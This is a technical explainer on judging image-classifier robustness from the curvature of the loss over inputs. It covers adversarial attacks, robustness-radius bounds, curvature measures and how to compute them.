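# Measuring neural network robustness by loss curvature averaged over a dataset

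## Loss landscapes over inputs and over weights

A neural network's loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and its loss landscape is the surface formed by the loss as the network's weights or inputs vary. Researchers first plotted the loss over the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to study how training converges. Work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them, led researchers to study the loss over inputs as well. The loss's curvature around an image, meaning how sharply it bends there, is related to how small a change to the image can alter the prediction. Measuring this curvature at single images or over a whole dataset is therefore one way to judge a classifier's robustness.

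### From logits to loss

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers, and the last layer puts out one score per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities,

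$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{c} e^{z_c}},$$

and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability: 0.41 if the true class is the first of the three, 2.41 if it is the third. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score.

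The loss only partly determines whether a prediction is right. If the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the true class has more than half of the probability, so the prediction is right. If it is above log *K* (2.30 for ten classes), the true class has less than 1/*K* of the probability, so another class has more and the prediction is wrong. Between those values, the prediction can be either right or wrong. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) uses the log *K* threshold to get from a rise in the loss to a change of prediction. A step like this is always needed to relate curvature, which is a property of the loss, to robustness, which is a property of the prediction.

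### Adversarial perturbations and attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network misclassify it. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) presents two common ways to define this precisely. The first is to look for the smallest change that alters the prediction, whose size is the input's robustness radius. The second is to fix a maximum size, the perturbation budget ε (epsilon), and look for the change within it that raises the loss most.

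Measuring the size of a change to the inputs or the weights requires a norm. The ℓ₂ norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. A budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, a common choice for CIFAR-10, lets each colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. If all 3,072 values in an image move by that much, the change has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so a budget is hard to interpret without its norm.

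The effect of a change to an input depends heavily on its direction, because the decision boundary is far away in most directions but close in a few. Random noise has to be very strong before it alters the predictions of most networks in practical use, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that a small adversarial perturbation exists for virtually any input.

Computing an exact robustness radius for a deep network usually takes too much computation, so researchers run attacks instead. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves every input value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, usually from a random starting point, and after each step brings the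 result back within ε of the original input if it has moved too far. AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) runs several different attacks on the same input. It is a more reliable test than PGD alone because PGD can miss small harmful perturbations when the gradients don't point toward them, a problem called gradient masking.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and it depends on the attack. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), ran several attacks at ε = 8/255 on the same kind of CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18. Its robust accuracy was 45.0% under the ten-step PGD attack used in its training, 42.7% under AutoPGD, a variant that searches for good step sizes, and 49.4% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Each figure is an upper limit on the robust accuracy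 under a perfect attack, because a real attack can miss harmful perturbations. With a perfect attack, robust accuracy at ε would be exactly the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose robustness radius exceeds ε. Walter and colleagues use a much stricter definition, under which a classifier is robust on a dataset at a given radius only if it is robust at every example.

Adversarial training means training on inputs perturbed to raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, giving clean and perturbed images equal weight, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in the form that most later work has followed:

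$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y;\theta)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the weights, δ for the perturbation and ℓ for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which they carried out with PGD, and the outer minimum is the training. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests, a high figure for its time. Accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. In *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021) trained a separate ResNet-18 for each of several budgets and measured test accuracy under PGD: 69.7% at 4/255, 51.0% at 8/255 and 25.6% at 16/255.

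Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a function doesn't have to be highly curved to be vulnerable to small input changes. Suppose a linear score $w^\top x$ has *n* inputs and weights of average magnitude *m*. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by ε*mn*. This shift grows with the number of inputs, and an MNIST image has 784 of them. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error went to 99% error at ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. The score of such a model has no curvature, but its slope is steep enough for small input changes to cause errors, and a measure of curvature alone would miss that.

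### Slope and curvature in numbers

A function of two variables is enough to show what the terms mean. Take

$$f(u,v) = u + 2.5u^2 + 3uv + 2.5v^2.$$

The gradient is the vector of first derivatives, $(1+5u+3v,\; 3u+5v)$. At the origin it equals (1, 0), so *f* rises at a rate of 1 along *u* and is level along *v*. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

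and because *f* is quadratic, *H* is the same at every point. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor of the stretch. Multiplying *H* by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so the eigenvalues are 8 and 2. The curvature of *f* along a direction *d* of length one is $d^\top H d$. It is 8 along the first diagonal, 2 along the second, and somewhere between the two in every other direction. (A negative eigenvalue would mean that the function bends downwards along its eigenvector.)

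A step of length *t* from the origin along *d* changes *f* by

$$t\, g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2} t^2\, d^\top H d,$$

where *g* is the gradient at the origin. Both diagonals have the same slope there, about 0.71. A step of 0.01 raises *f* by 0.0075 along the first and 0.0072 along the second, which is hardly a difference. A step of length 1 raises it by 4.71 and 1.71. Close to the starting point the slope decides almost everything; further out the curvature takes over, because its part grows with the square of the distance.

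The formula only approximates a real network's loss near the chosen point, but slope and curvature still lead to a bound on the robustness radius. The input gradient of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 entries, and the input Hessian has 3,072 × 3,072, or about 9.4 million. The Hessian's eigenvalues, in sorted order, are called the curvature profile. Their largest absolute value is the spectral norm, which is 8 for the small matrix above.

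### Two landscapes from one loss

The loss on one labelled example, $\ell(x,y;\theta)$, depends on the input *x* and the weights θ. The input-space loss landscape shows how the loss varies with the input when the weights are fixed, and the weight-space loss landscape shows how it varies with the weights when the data are fixed. Both have gradients, Hessians and eigenvalues, and people describe both as flat or sharp, which causes confusion.

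In weight space the averaging over data comes first. Training minimises the mean loss over *N* examples,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),$$

and this is a single function with a single Hessian at each setting of the weights. That Hessian is also the mean of the examples' separate Hessians, which is how Walter and colleagues write it. Nobody has to decide anything here. All the examples share the same weights, so a step in weight space moves every example's loss at once, and the mean loss is the quantity that training cares to lower.

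In input space, each image is a separate point with its own Hessian. Ten thousand test images give ten thousand Hessians, and how we combine them can completely change the result. Suppose the curvature along one direction is +4 at one image and −4 at another, and is zero in every orthogonal direction at both. The mean of the two Hessians is zero, which suggests a flat landscape, but the mean of their spectral norms is 4. The mean Hessian describes how the mean loss curves when the same perturbation is added to every image, whereas an attacker can usually choose a different perturbation for each image.

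### Why people confuse the two

For a linear model there is a real link. If an input *x* grows by a small fraction δ of itself, then

$$w(x+\delta x) = wx + w\,\delta x = (w+\delta w)x,$$

so a change to the input has the same effect as a change to the weights. With *w* = (2, −1) and *x* = (3, 1) the output is 5, and a 10% increase in either *w* or *x* makes it 5.5. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same identity for convolutional layers. It is then tempting to argue that if the loss is flat over the weights, small weight changes leave it alone, and therefore so do small input changes. Walter and colleagues write out this argument and then warn that it oversimplifies neural networks, whose nonlinear layers change a perturbation as it passes through.

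The argument that a weight change can reproduce an input perturbation works for only one input at a time, even before any nonlinearity. Let *W* be the weight matrix of a fully connected first layer and *r* any perturbation of *x*. The weight change $\Delta W = W r x^\top / \|x\|^2$ reproduces the perturbation exactly, since $(W+\Delta W)x = W(x+r)$. But $\Delta W$ also affects every other image $x'$, as if we had added *r* scaled by $x^\top x'/\|x\|^2$. An attacker would have chosen a different perturbation for $x'$. Flatness of the mean loss over the weights therefore describes changes that affect all the images together, and the loss at any one of them can still be steep.

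Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, describes a case with three training examples. All have the input *x* = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0, and the model gives class 1 the probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta x})$. The total loss is lowest at β = log 2, where that probability is 2/3. The derivatives of the three losses with respect to β are then −1/3, −1/3 and +2/3, which sum to zero, as they must at a minimum, although none is zero. The loss on a class-1 example still changes with its input, and moving that input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by about 0.0023. Opazo uses this case to criticize a robustness guarantee by Walter and colleagues that leaves out the slope at each example. He calculates that the guarantee understates the rise in loss by a factor of more than 210.

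A network's loss can be flat in one landscape and steep in the other. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2019) plots both surfaces for a ResNet whose loss had a flat minimum over its weights but was very uneven over its inputs. Because the plots cover only one network, they show that this combination occurs but give little evidence of how common it is.

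More evidence supports the opposite combination, a landscape that is sharp over weights and flat over inputs. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and found that the 20 largest eigenvalues of the weight Hessian rose with the budget. Yamada and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression, assuming the loss reaches its minimum at every data point, and found that the top eigenvalues grew almost linearly with ε on handwritten 0s and 1s. Adversarial training also appears to flatten the landscape over inputs. Yu and colleagues plotted the true class's logit minus the highest other logit around an MNIST image, and for an adversarially trained network they found a plateau that extended to about the training budget of 0.3.

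The two landscapes normally differ in their loss function as well as their axes. The weight-space results concern the adversarial loss, which is the mean of each example's worst loss within the perturbation budget, while the input-space landscape uses the ordinary loss. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) treats flatness over inputs and flatness over parameters as separate lines of research. Whether flatness over weights predicts robustness, a subject of *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), is an empirical question that an identity for linear models cannot settle.

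To judge robustness from the input-space landscape, one must first choose whether to measure the largest eigenvalue, the whole curvature profile, or curvature relative to slope at each input. One must then decide how to summarise thousands of these measurements as a single number for the dataset, and how far to trust that number as evidence about robustness, since it depends only on the shape of the loss very near the measured inputs.

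## How curvature limits robustness at one input

A correctly classified image is close to a misclassified one if the loss needs to rise only a little to change the prediction, or if it rises quickly as the image changes. How quickly the loss rises depends on its slope and curvature. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) combined the required rise, the slope and the curvature into lower and upper bounds on the robustness radius.

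### The lower bound

Take a classifier with two classes and an image *x* that it gets right. The prediction changes when the loss passes the threshold *t* = log 2. The loss margin *c* = *t* − ℓ(*x*) is the rise that an attacker needs. Now assume that the loss around *x* is quadratic,

$$\ell(x+r) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r,$$

where *g* is the input gradient at *x* and *H* is the input Hessian. The robustness radius is then the length of $r^*$, the shortest perturbation that raises this expression by *c*.

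Suppose that *r* has length α. The slope term is at most $\|g\|\alpha$, and it gets that large only if *r* points along the gradient. The curvature term is at most $\tfrac12\nu\alpha^2$, where ν is the largest eigenvalue of *H* (the derivation assumes it isn't negative), and it gets that large only if *r* points along the matching eigenvector *u*. A perturbation of length α can therefore change the prediction only if

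$$\|g\|\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2 \ge c.$$

The left side grows with α, so α must be at least the positive solution of the corresponding equation:

$$\|r^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right) \;=\; \frac{2c}{\|g\|+\sqrt{\|g\|^2+2\nu c}}.$$

The two forms are equal, but the second also works at ν = 0, where it gives $c/\|g\|$, the margin divided by the slope.

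With a slope of 1 and a margin of 0.5, which corresponds to a true-class probability of about 0.82, the bound is 0.50 at ν = 0, 0.41 at ν = 1, 0.23 at ν = 10 and 0.09 at ν = 100. Once curvature dominates, the bound is close to $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, so halving the radius takes four times the curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a simpler lower bound, $c/\|g\| - 2\nu c^2/\|g\|^3$, but it is much looser and reaches zero at ν = 1 in this example.

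### The upper bound and the measured alignment

For an upper bound it's enough to find one perturbation that works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues step along *u*, in whichever of its two directions the loss slopes upwards. The slope in that direction is $|g^\top u|$ and the curvature is ν, so the same calculation gives

$$\|r^*\| \;\le\; \frac{2c}{|g^\top u|+\sqrt{(g^\top u)^2+2\nu c}}.$$

The upper bound differs from the lower bound only in using the gradient's component along *u* instead of its full length. If the gradient points along *u*, the bounds are equal. If it is perpendicular to *u*, the upper bound is $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$. High curvature therefore keeps the radius small even where the slope is zero, as long as the quadratic approximation holds.

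Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the alignment $|g^\top u|/\|g\|$ at 1,000 CIFAR-10 test points. It averaged 0.43 for a normally trained network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, which is a short extra round of training on adversarial examples. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would have an alignment of about 0.02. The table gives the bounds for a slope of 1 and a margin of 0.5, with the upper bound computed for each average alignment.

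| Top eigenvalue ν | Lower bound | Upper bound, alignment 0.43 | Upper bound, alignment 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.16 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Part of this alignment comes from the loss function. If a two-class model has a linear score $w^\top x$ and gives the true class probability *p*, its loss has the Hessian $p(1-p)\,ww^\top$. The loss therefore curves only along *w*, which is also the direction of the gradient, so the alignment is exactly 1. One would expect the rise from 0.43 to 0.90 if fine-tuning made the network's scores more nearly linear.

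The bounds are further apart with more than two classes, because the lower bound still uses the threshold log 2 but the upper bound has to use log *K*. For a ten-class network with a slope of 1, ν = 10 and an alignment of 0.43, an image with a loss of 0.19 has a radius between 0.23 and 0.61. With two classes the range would be 0.23 to 0.28.

### A small gradient with high curvature

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, bounded the change in the loss instead of the radius. Their bound uses the normalised curvature $\mathcal{C}(x)$, which is the Hessian's spectral norm divided by the gradient's length. If the loss is locally quadratic, a perturbation *r* changes it by at most

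$$\|r\|\,\|g\|\,\big(1+\|r\|\,\mathcal{C}(x)\big).$$

The 1 in the brackets stands for the slope at the image, and the other term allows for the slope getting steeper away from it. At a distance of $1/\mathcal{C}(x)$, the slope can have doubled.

Suppose a defence lowers the slope at an image from 1 to 0.1 but leaves ν at 100, with a margin of 0.5 as before. The lower bound above on the radius rises only from 0.090 to 0.099, whereas an estimate based on slope alone would rise from 0.5 to 5. The normalised curvature is now 1,000, and a step of 0.01 is enough to make the slope 11 times as steep. The small gradient protects the image only in its immediate surroundings, which Srinivas and colleagues describe as a form of gradient masking.

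Srinivas and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't assume a quadratic loss. It replaces the bracket with $1+\|r\|\delta\, e^{\|r\|\delta}$, where δ is the largest normalised curvature at any input. This factor grows too fast to certify anything about an ordinary network. They measured an average normalised curvature of about 271 for a normally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Even if δ were only equal to that average, the factor would be about ten million at a perturbation length of 0.05, the smallest they used in their attacks.

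### Are networks too linear or not linear enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as generally accepted but proposed another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that a more linear loss makes a network more robust, and found this somewhat surprising given the earlier work.

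In theory the two views are compatible, because one is about slope and the other about curvature. At a margin of 0.5, a loss with a slope of 10 and no curvature has a radius of 0.05, while one with a slope of 1 and a curvature of 100 has a radius of 0.09. A linear loss can therefore be more vulnerable than a curved one. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the equivalent condition for a linear classifier: small adversarial perturbations exist if $|w^\top x|$ is much smaller than $\|w\|$. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports the objection that linear classifiers don't always suffer from adversarial examples. The condition accounts for this, since it isn't met when a classifier's scores are large compared with its weights.

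The main disagreement is whether deep networks are close to linear over the distances that attacks cover. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks made up of many linear pieces. An image and its FGSM example usually lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper takes this to refute the linear explanation. I give this result less weight because a function can have many pieces and still be almost linear if its slope barely changes from one to the next.

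Attack results are better evidence of how close the loss is to linear. If it were linear across the whole budget, no ℓ∞ attack could be stronger than a single FGSM step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255, and its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM but 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After adversarial fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The normally trained network's loss was therefore far from linear at that scale, while the fine-tuned network's loss was much closer to linear.

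"Linear" can also describe the decision boundary, whose curvature is a different quantity from that of the loss. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured boundary curvature for 50 correctly classified test images and found flatter boundaries after adversarial training. A flat boundary can still be close to an image, since a linear classifier's boundary is flat at any distance. But at the boundary point nearest to an image, the boundary can't curve around the image more tightly than a circle whose radius is the distance between them, because another part of the boundary would then be nearer.

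### Where the quadratic assumption fails

Both bounds describe the quadratic approximation, so the network's true radius can differ from them even where they meet. For example, if a two-class model has a linear score with weights of length 1, an image with a score of 5 is exactly 5 away from the boundary. Because the model is very confident, the loss at the image is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0067 and a curvature of 0.0066. The margin is 0.686, and the two bounds coincide at 13.4. The supposed lower bound is more than twice the true radius because the slope and curvature both increase toward the boundary.

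In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) apply the same bounds to a two-class network's score instead of its loss, which gives the correct radius of 5 in this example. They present the argument as intuition and say they haven't proved that robustness always falls as the activation function's curvature rises.

Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, cause another problem. Their logits are piecewise linear, so the Hessian of the logits is zero almost everywhere, even though their slope changes abruptly between pieces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare gradients at points a finite distance apart, which picks up changes of slope that the exact Hessian misses.

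To turn the lower bound into a guarantee, one needs a limit on the curvature everywhere the perturbation could go. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived such limits for networks with smooth activations. Let *f* be the true class's logit minus another class's, and suppose that the eigenvalues of its Hessian lie between *m* < 0 and *M* > 0 at every input. They minimise

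$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-x_0\|^2+\eta f(x)$$

over *x*, where $x_0$ is the original image. For any η between −1/*M* and −1/*m* this function is convex, so its minimum is easy to find, and the minimum gives a lower bound on half the squared distance to the boundary. They then choose the η that gives the best bound. If the minimising point lies on the boundary, it is provably the closest boundary point. This happened in 44%, 23% and 20% of cases for MNIST networks with two, three and four layers. Deep networks trained without a curvature penalty can have very large values of *m* and *M*, and the guaranteed radius is then very small.

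Two results from 2026 limit the curvature of the last stages of a network. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) uses the fact that the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits never has a spectral norm above ½. Opazo works one step earlier, with the features that the last layer receives. There the curvature never exceeds $D^2/4$, where *D* is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. Putting $\nu = D^2/4$ into the lower bound, with a permitted rise in the loss ε in place of *c*, gives

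$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\|g_h\|+\sqrt{\|g_h\|^2+D^2\varepsilon/2}},$$

where $g_h$ is the gradient with respect to the features. No perturbation of the features shorter than this can raise the loss by more than ε, and the proof needs no quadratic approximation.

Opazo checked the underlying bound on 10,240 combinations of network and image, from five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. For perturbations of one hundred-thousandth of the feature vector's length, the bound was typically 4% above the actual rise in the loss. For perturbations of one hundredth, it was typically 38 times the actual rise. The gradient term is essential, because with a permitted rise of 0.10, a radius calculated from curvature alone allowed a larger rise in 24% of cases. Getting a radius for the image also requires dividing the radius in feature space by the largest factor by which the earlier layers can stretch a distance,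 and the known limits on this factor are usually loose for large networks.

### Other norms

The bounds measure perturbations by Euclidean length, while many attacks use an ℓ∞ budget. For a CIFAR-10 image, a Euclidean radius of 0.41 guarantees only that the ℓ∞ radius is between 0.41/√3072 and 0.41, or about 2/255 to 105/255. This range is too wide to determine whether the image is safe at the usual budget of 8/255.

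A direct ℓ∞ calculation needs a different measure of slope. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that each norm used to measure perturbations has a dual norm for measuring the gradient. For ℓ∞ this is the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so a linear loss can rise by up to ε times that sum. *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* (2019) takes the largest ℓ₁ norm of the gradient anywhere within the perturbation budget. Multiplying that value by ε gives a limit on the rise in the loss without a quadratic approximation, but finding it is a search problem much like the attack itself.

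### Changing curvature alone

The bounds imply that lower curvature means a larger radius if the slope and the margin stay the same, but in real networks they usually change too. When Srinivas and colleagues trained a network with a penalty on only the gradient's length, the average length fell from 19.7 to 8.9 and the average normalised curvature fell from 271 to 89. They suggest that this is partly because one component of the loss Hessian is built from the gradients of the logits, so smaller gradients make it smaller too. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that a gradient penalty and adversarial training each reduced normalised curvature by a factor of more than a thousand. When a robust network has low curvature, its smaller gradients may therefore account for much of the robustness, and dividing the curvature by the gradient's length doesn't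 fully separate the effects of curvature and gradient size.

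## Choosing a curvature measure and computing it

The bounds by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a single eigenvalue of the input Hessian. Other researchers use "curvature" to mean norms, sums of eigenvalues, ratios, or errors of a straight-line approximation. These measures can rank two networks in opposite orders. They require anywhere from two gradient computations per image to several thousand, and for ReLU networks the result also depends on a step size the researcher must choose.

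### Measures built from eigenvalues

The bounds use the top eigenvalue ν, with its sign, because an attacker needs to raise the loss and only upward bending adds to it. The spectral norm uses the eigenvalues' absolute values, so strong downward bending raises it too. The spectral norm limits how fast the gradient can change. If the loss is quadratic, a step of length *t* changes the gradient by at most *t* times this norm.

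The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the Hessian's squared eigenvalues or, equivalently, of its squared entries. It is at least as large as the spectral norm and, for a CIFAR-10 image, at most √3072 (about 55) times as large. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. Dividing it by 3,072, the number of input dimensions, gives the average curvature over all directions.

The table compares these measures for four invented Hessians. The last column gives the lower bound on the robustness radius for a slope of 1 and a loss margin of 0.5.

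| Non-zero eigenvalues | Top eigenvalue | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Trace | Lower bound on radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 8 and −8 | 8 | 8 | 11.3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −8 and 2 | 2 | 8 | 8.2 | −6 | 0.37 |
| 64 eigenvalues of 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 64 | 0.41 |

The trace is a poor guide to robustness for two reasons. Upward and downward bending enter it with opposite signs, so eigenvalues of 8 and −8 cancel, although an attacker can still use the direction with eigenvalue 8. The trace is also highest for the Hessian with the best lower bound, because 64 small eigenvalues add up to more than one large one.

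Real networks can easily have eigenvalues of both signs. Singla and colleagues work out the Hessian for a two-layer network with the score $f(x)=w_2^\top\sigma(W_1x)$, where σ is the activation function:

$$\nabla^2 f(x) = W_1^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,W_1.$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each hidden unit adds curvature along its own row of $W_1$, and the sign of that curvature depends on σ″ and the unit's output weight. A network with both positive and negative output weights therefore usually curves upward in some directions and downward in others at the same input.

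The Frobenius norm avoids cancellation between positive and negative eigenvalues and is easy to estimate, but many small eigenvalues can raise it as much as one large one. Srinivas and colleagues prefer the spectral norm because it gives tighter bounds on the loss. The choice matters less when a few eigenvalues dominate, a pattern Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in their curvature profiles.

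The full curvature profile contains all the information in the other four measures, and it shows whether a large Frobenius norm comes from one direction or from hundreds. But it consists of 3,072 numbers per CIFAR-10 image and takes thousands of gradient computations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed it at 100 random test images and plotted the average.

### Curvature relative to slope

Suppose we multiply the loss by a positive constant *k*. The gradient becomes *kg* and the Hessian becomes *kH*, so the top eigenvalue, both norms and the trace all grow by a factor of *k*. Predictions and robustness radii stay the same. The normalised curvature also stays the same:

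$$\frac{\|kH\|}{\|kg\|}=\frac{\|H\|}{\|g\|}=\mathcal{C}(x).$$

Deep learning software often averages the loss over a batch of images by default. With 100 images in a batch, this makes each image's gradient and Hessian 100 times too small but leaves its normalised curvature correct.

Normalised curvature also has a direct role in the lower bound on the radius. Let $a=c/\|g\|$ be the loss margin divided by the slope, which is the bound for a loss with no curvature. Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier bound by $\|g\|$, and using the fact that ν is at most the spectral norm, gives

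$$\|r^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{2a}{1+\sqrt{1+2a\,\mathcal{C}(x)}}.$$

The product $a\,\mathcal{C}(x)$ therefore determines how far the bound falls below $a$. If the product is 1, the bound is $0.73a$, and if it is 10, the bound is $0.36a$. Normalised curvature does not measure $a$, so two networks can have the same normalised curvature and very different radii. Srinivas and colleagues intended this, because they wanted a measure that could be low for a network with steep gradients and poor robustness.

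Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the normalised curvature, although multiplying the loss by a constant does not. For a two-class model with a linear score $w^\top x$, the loss has slope $(1-p)\|w\|$ and curvature $p(1-p)\|w\|^2$, where *p* is the true class's probability. Dividing the curvature by the slope gives $p\|w\|$. Making all the weights ten times as large leaves the decision boundary where it was, but raises the normalised curvature about tenfold at an image the model classifies correctly and confidently. Two networks can therefore differ in normalised curvature only because they differ in confidence.

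The ratio is also unstable at images where the gradient almost vanishes. Srinivas and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, and the size of this constant can affect the result. In the linear model with weights of length 1, an image with a score of 20 has a gradient of length 2 × 10⁻⁹ and a normalised curvature of almost exactly 1. Adding 10⁻⁶ to the denominator would reduce the normalised curvature to 0.002.

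### Departure from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far the loss departs from its straight-line approximation anywhere within the perturbation budget ε:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top g\big|.$$

This is the local linearity error. For any perturbation δ within the budget,

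$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\;\le\;|\delta^\top g|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

The proof adds and subtracts $\delta^\top g$ inside the absolute value on the left and applies the triangle inequality. It doesn't assume that the loss is quadratic, which is the measure's main advantage over the Hessian-based ones. If the loss is quadratic and the budget is Euclidean, γ equals $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$ times the spectral norm of the Hessian. With an ℓ∞ budget of the same ε, it can be up to 3,072 times as large, because the corners of the allowed region are much further from the input.

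Multiplying the loss by *k* also multiplies the error by *k*. The error depends on the budget too, so an error at 4/255 isn't comparable with one at 8/255. The largest drawback is the need to find the maximum. Qin and colleagues searched for it with 50 steps of PGD. A search that misses the worst perturbation underestimates the error, and the inequality above can then fail for the computed value.

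For cross-entropy, a small γ also limits the slope term. Qin and colleagues prove that

$$|\delta^\top g|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{p}\,\big(\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+e\big)},$$

where *p* is again the true class's probability and *e* is the error of a local quadratic approximation at δ. With *p* = 0.82, γ = 0.1 and *e* = 0, the slope term is at most 0.49. The reason is that cross-entropy curves when the logits change, even if the logits themselves are linear in the input. The limit is of little use at badly misclassified images, where *p* is close to zero. Qin and colleagues found that a training penalty on γ alone was effective, although adding a penalty on the slope term worked better on some datasets, especially ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

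Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced the search with random sampling, and *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* applies their version to ImageNet. It draws two random perturbations $\eta_1,\eta_2$ within the budget and a random number α between 0 and 1, then averages the square of

$$\alpha\,\ell(x+\eta_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x+\eta_2)-\ell\big(x+\alpha\eta_1+(1-\alpha)\eta_2\big).$$

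Each sample takes three evaluations of the loss and no gradients. For a quadratic loss, the expression equals $\tfrac12\alpha(1-\alpha)(\eta_1-\eta_2)^\top H(\eta_1-\eta_2)$. Its average before squaring is proportional to the trace of $H$, so positive and negative eigenvalues partly cancel. One sharply curved direction among thousands also affects this average much less than it affects Qin and colleagues' maximum, even though an attacker would look for that direction.

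### Multiplying by the Hessian without building it

In single precision (four bytes per number), the input Hessian takes up about 38 megabytes for a CIFAR-10 image and about 91 gigabytes for an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels. All the eigenvalue measures can be computed without storing the Hessian, because the algorithms need only Hessian-vector products, *Hv*, for chosen vectors *v*.

One way to compute the product *Hv* is automatic differentiation, in which software applies the chain rule to every operation in a program. Reverse mode works back from the loss and gives the whole gradient $g(x)$ in one backward pass, while forward mode gives the rate of change along one chosen direction. For a fixed *v*, $g(x)^\top v$ is a single number whose gradient with respect to *x* is *Hv*, so the software can compute the gradient, take its dot product with *v* and differentiate the result.

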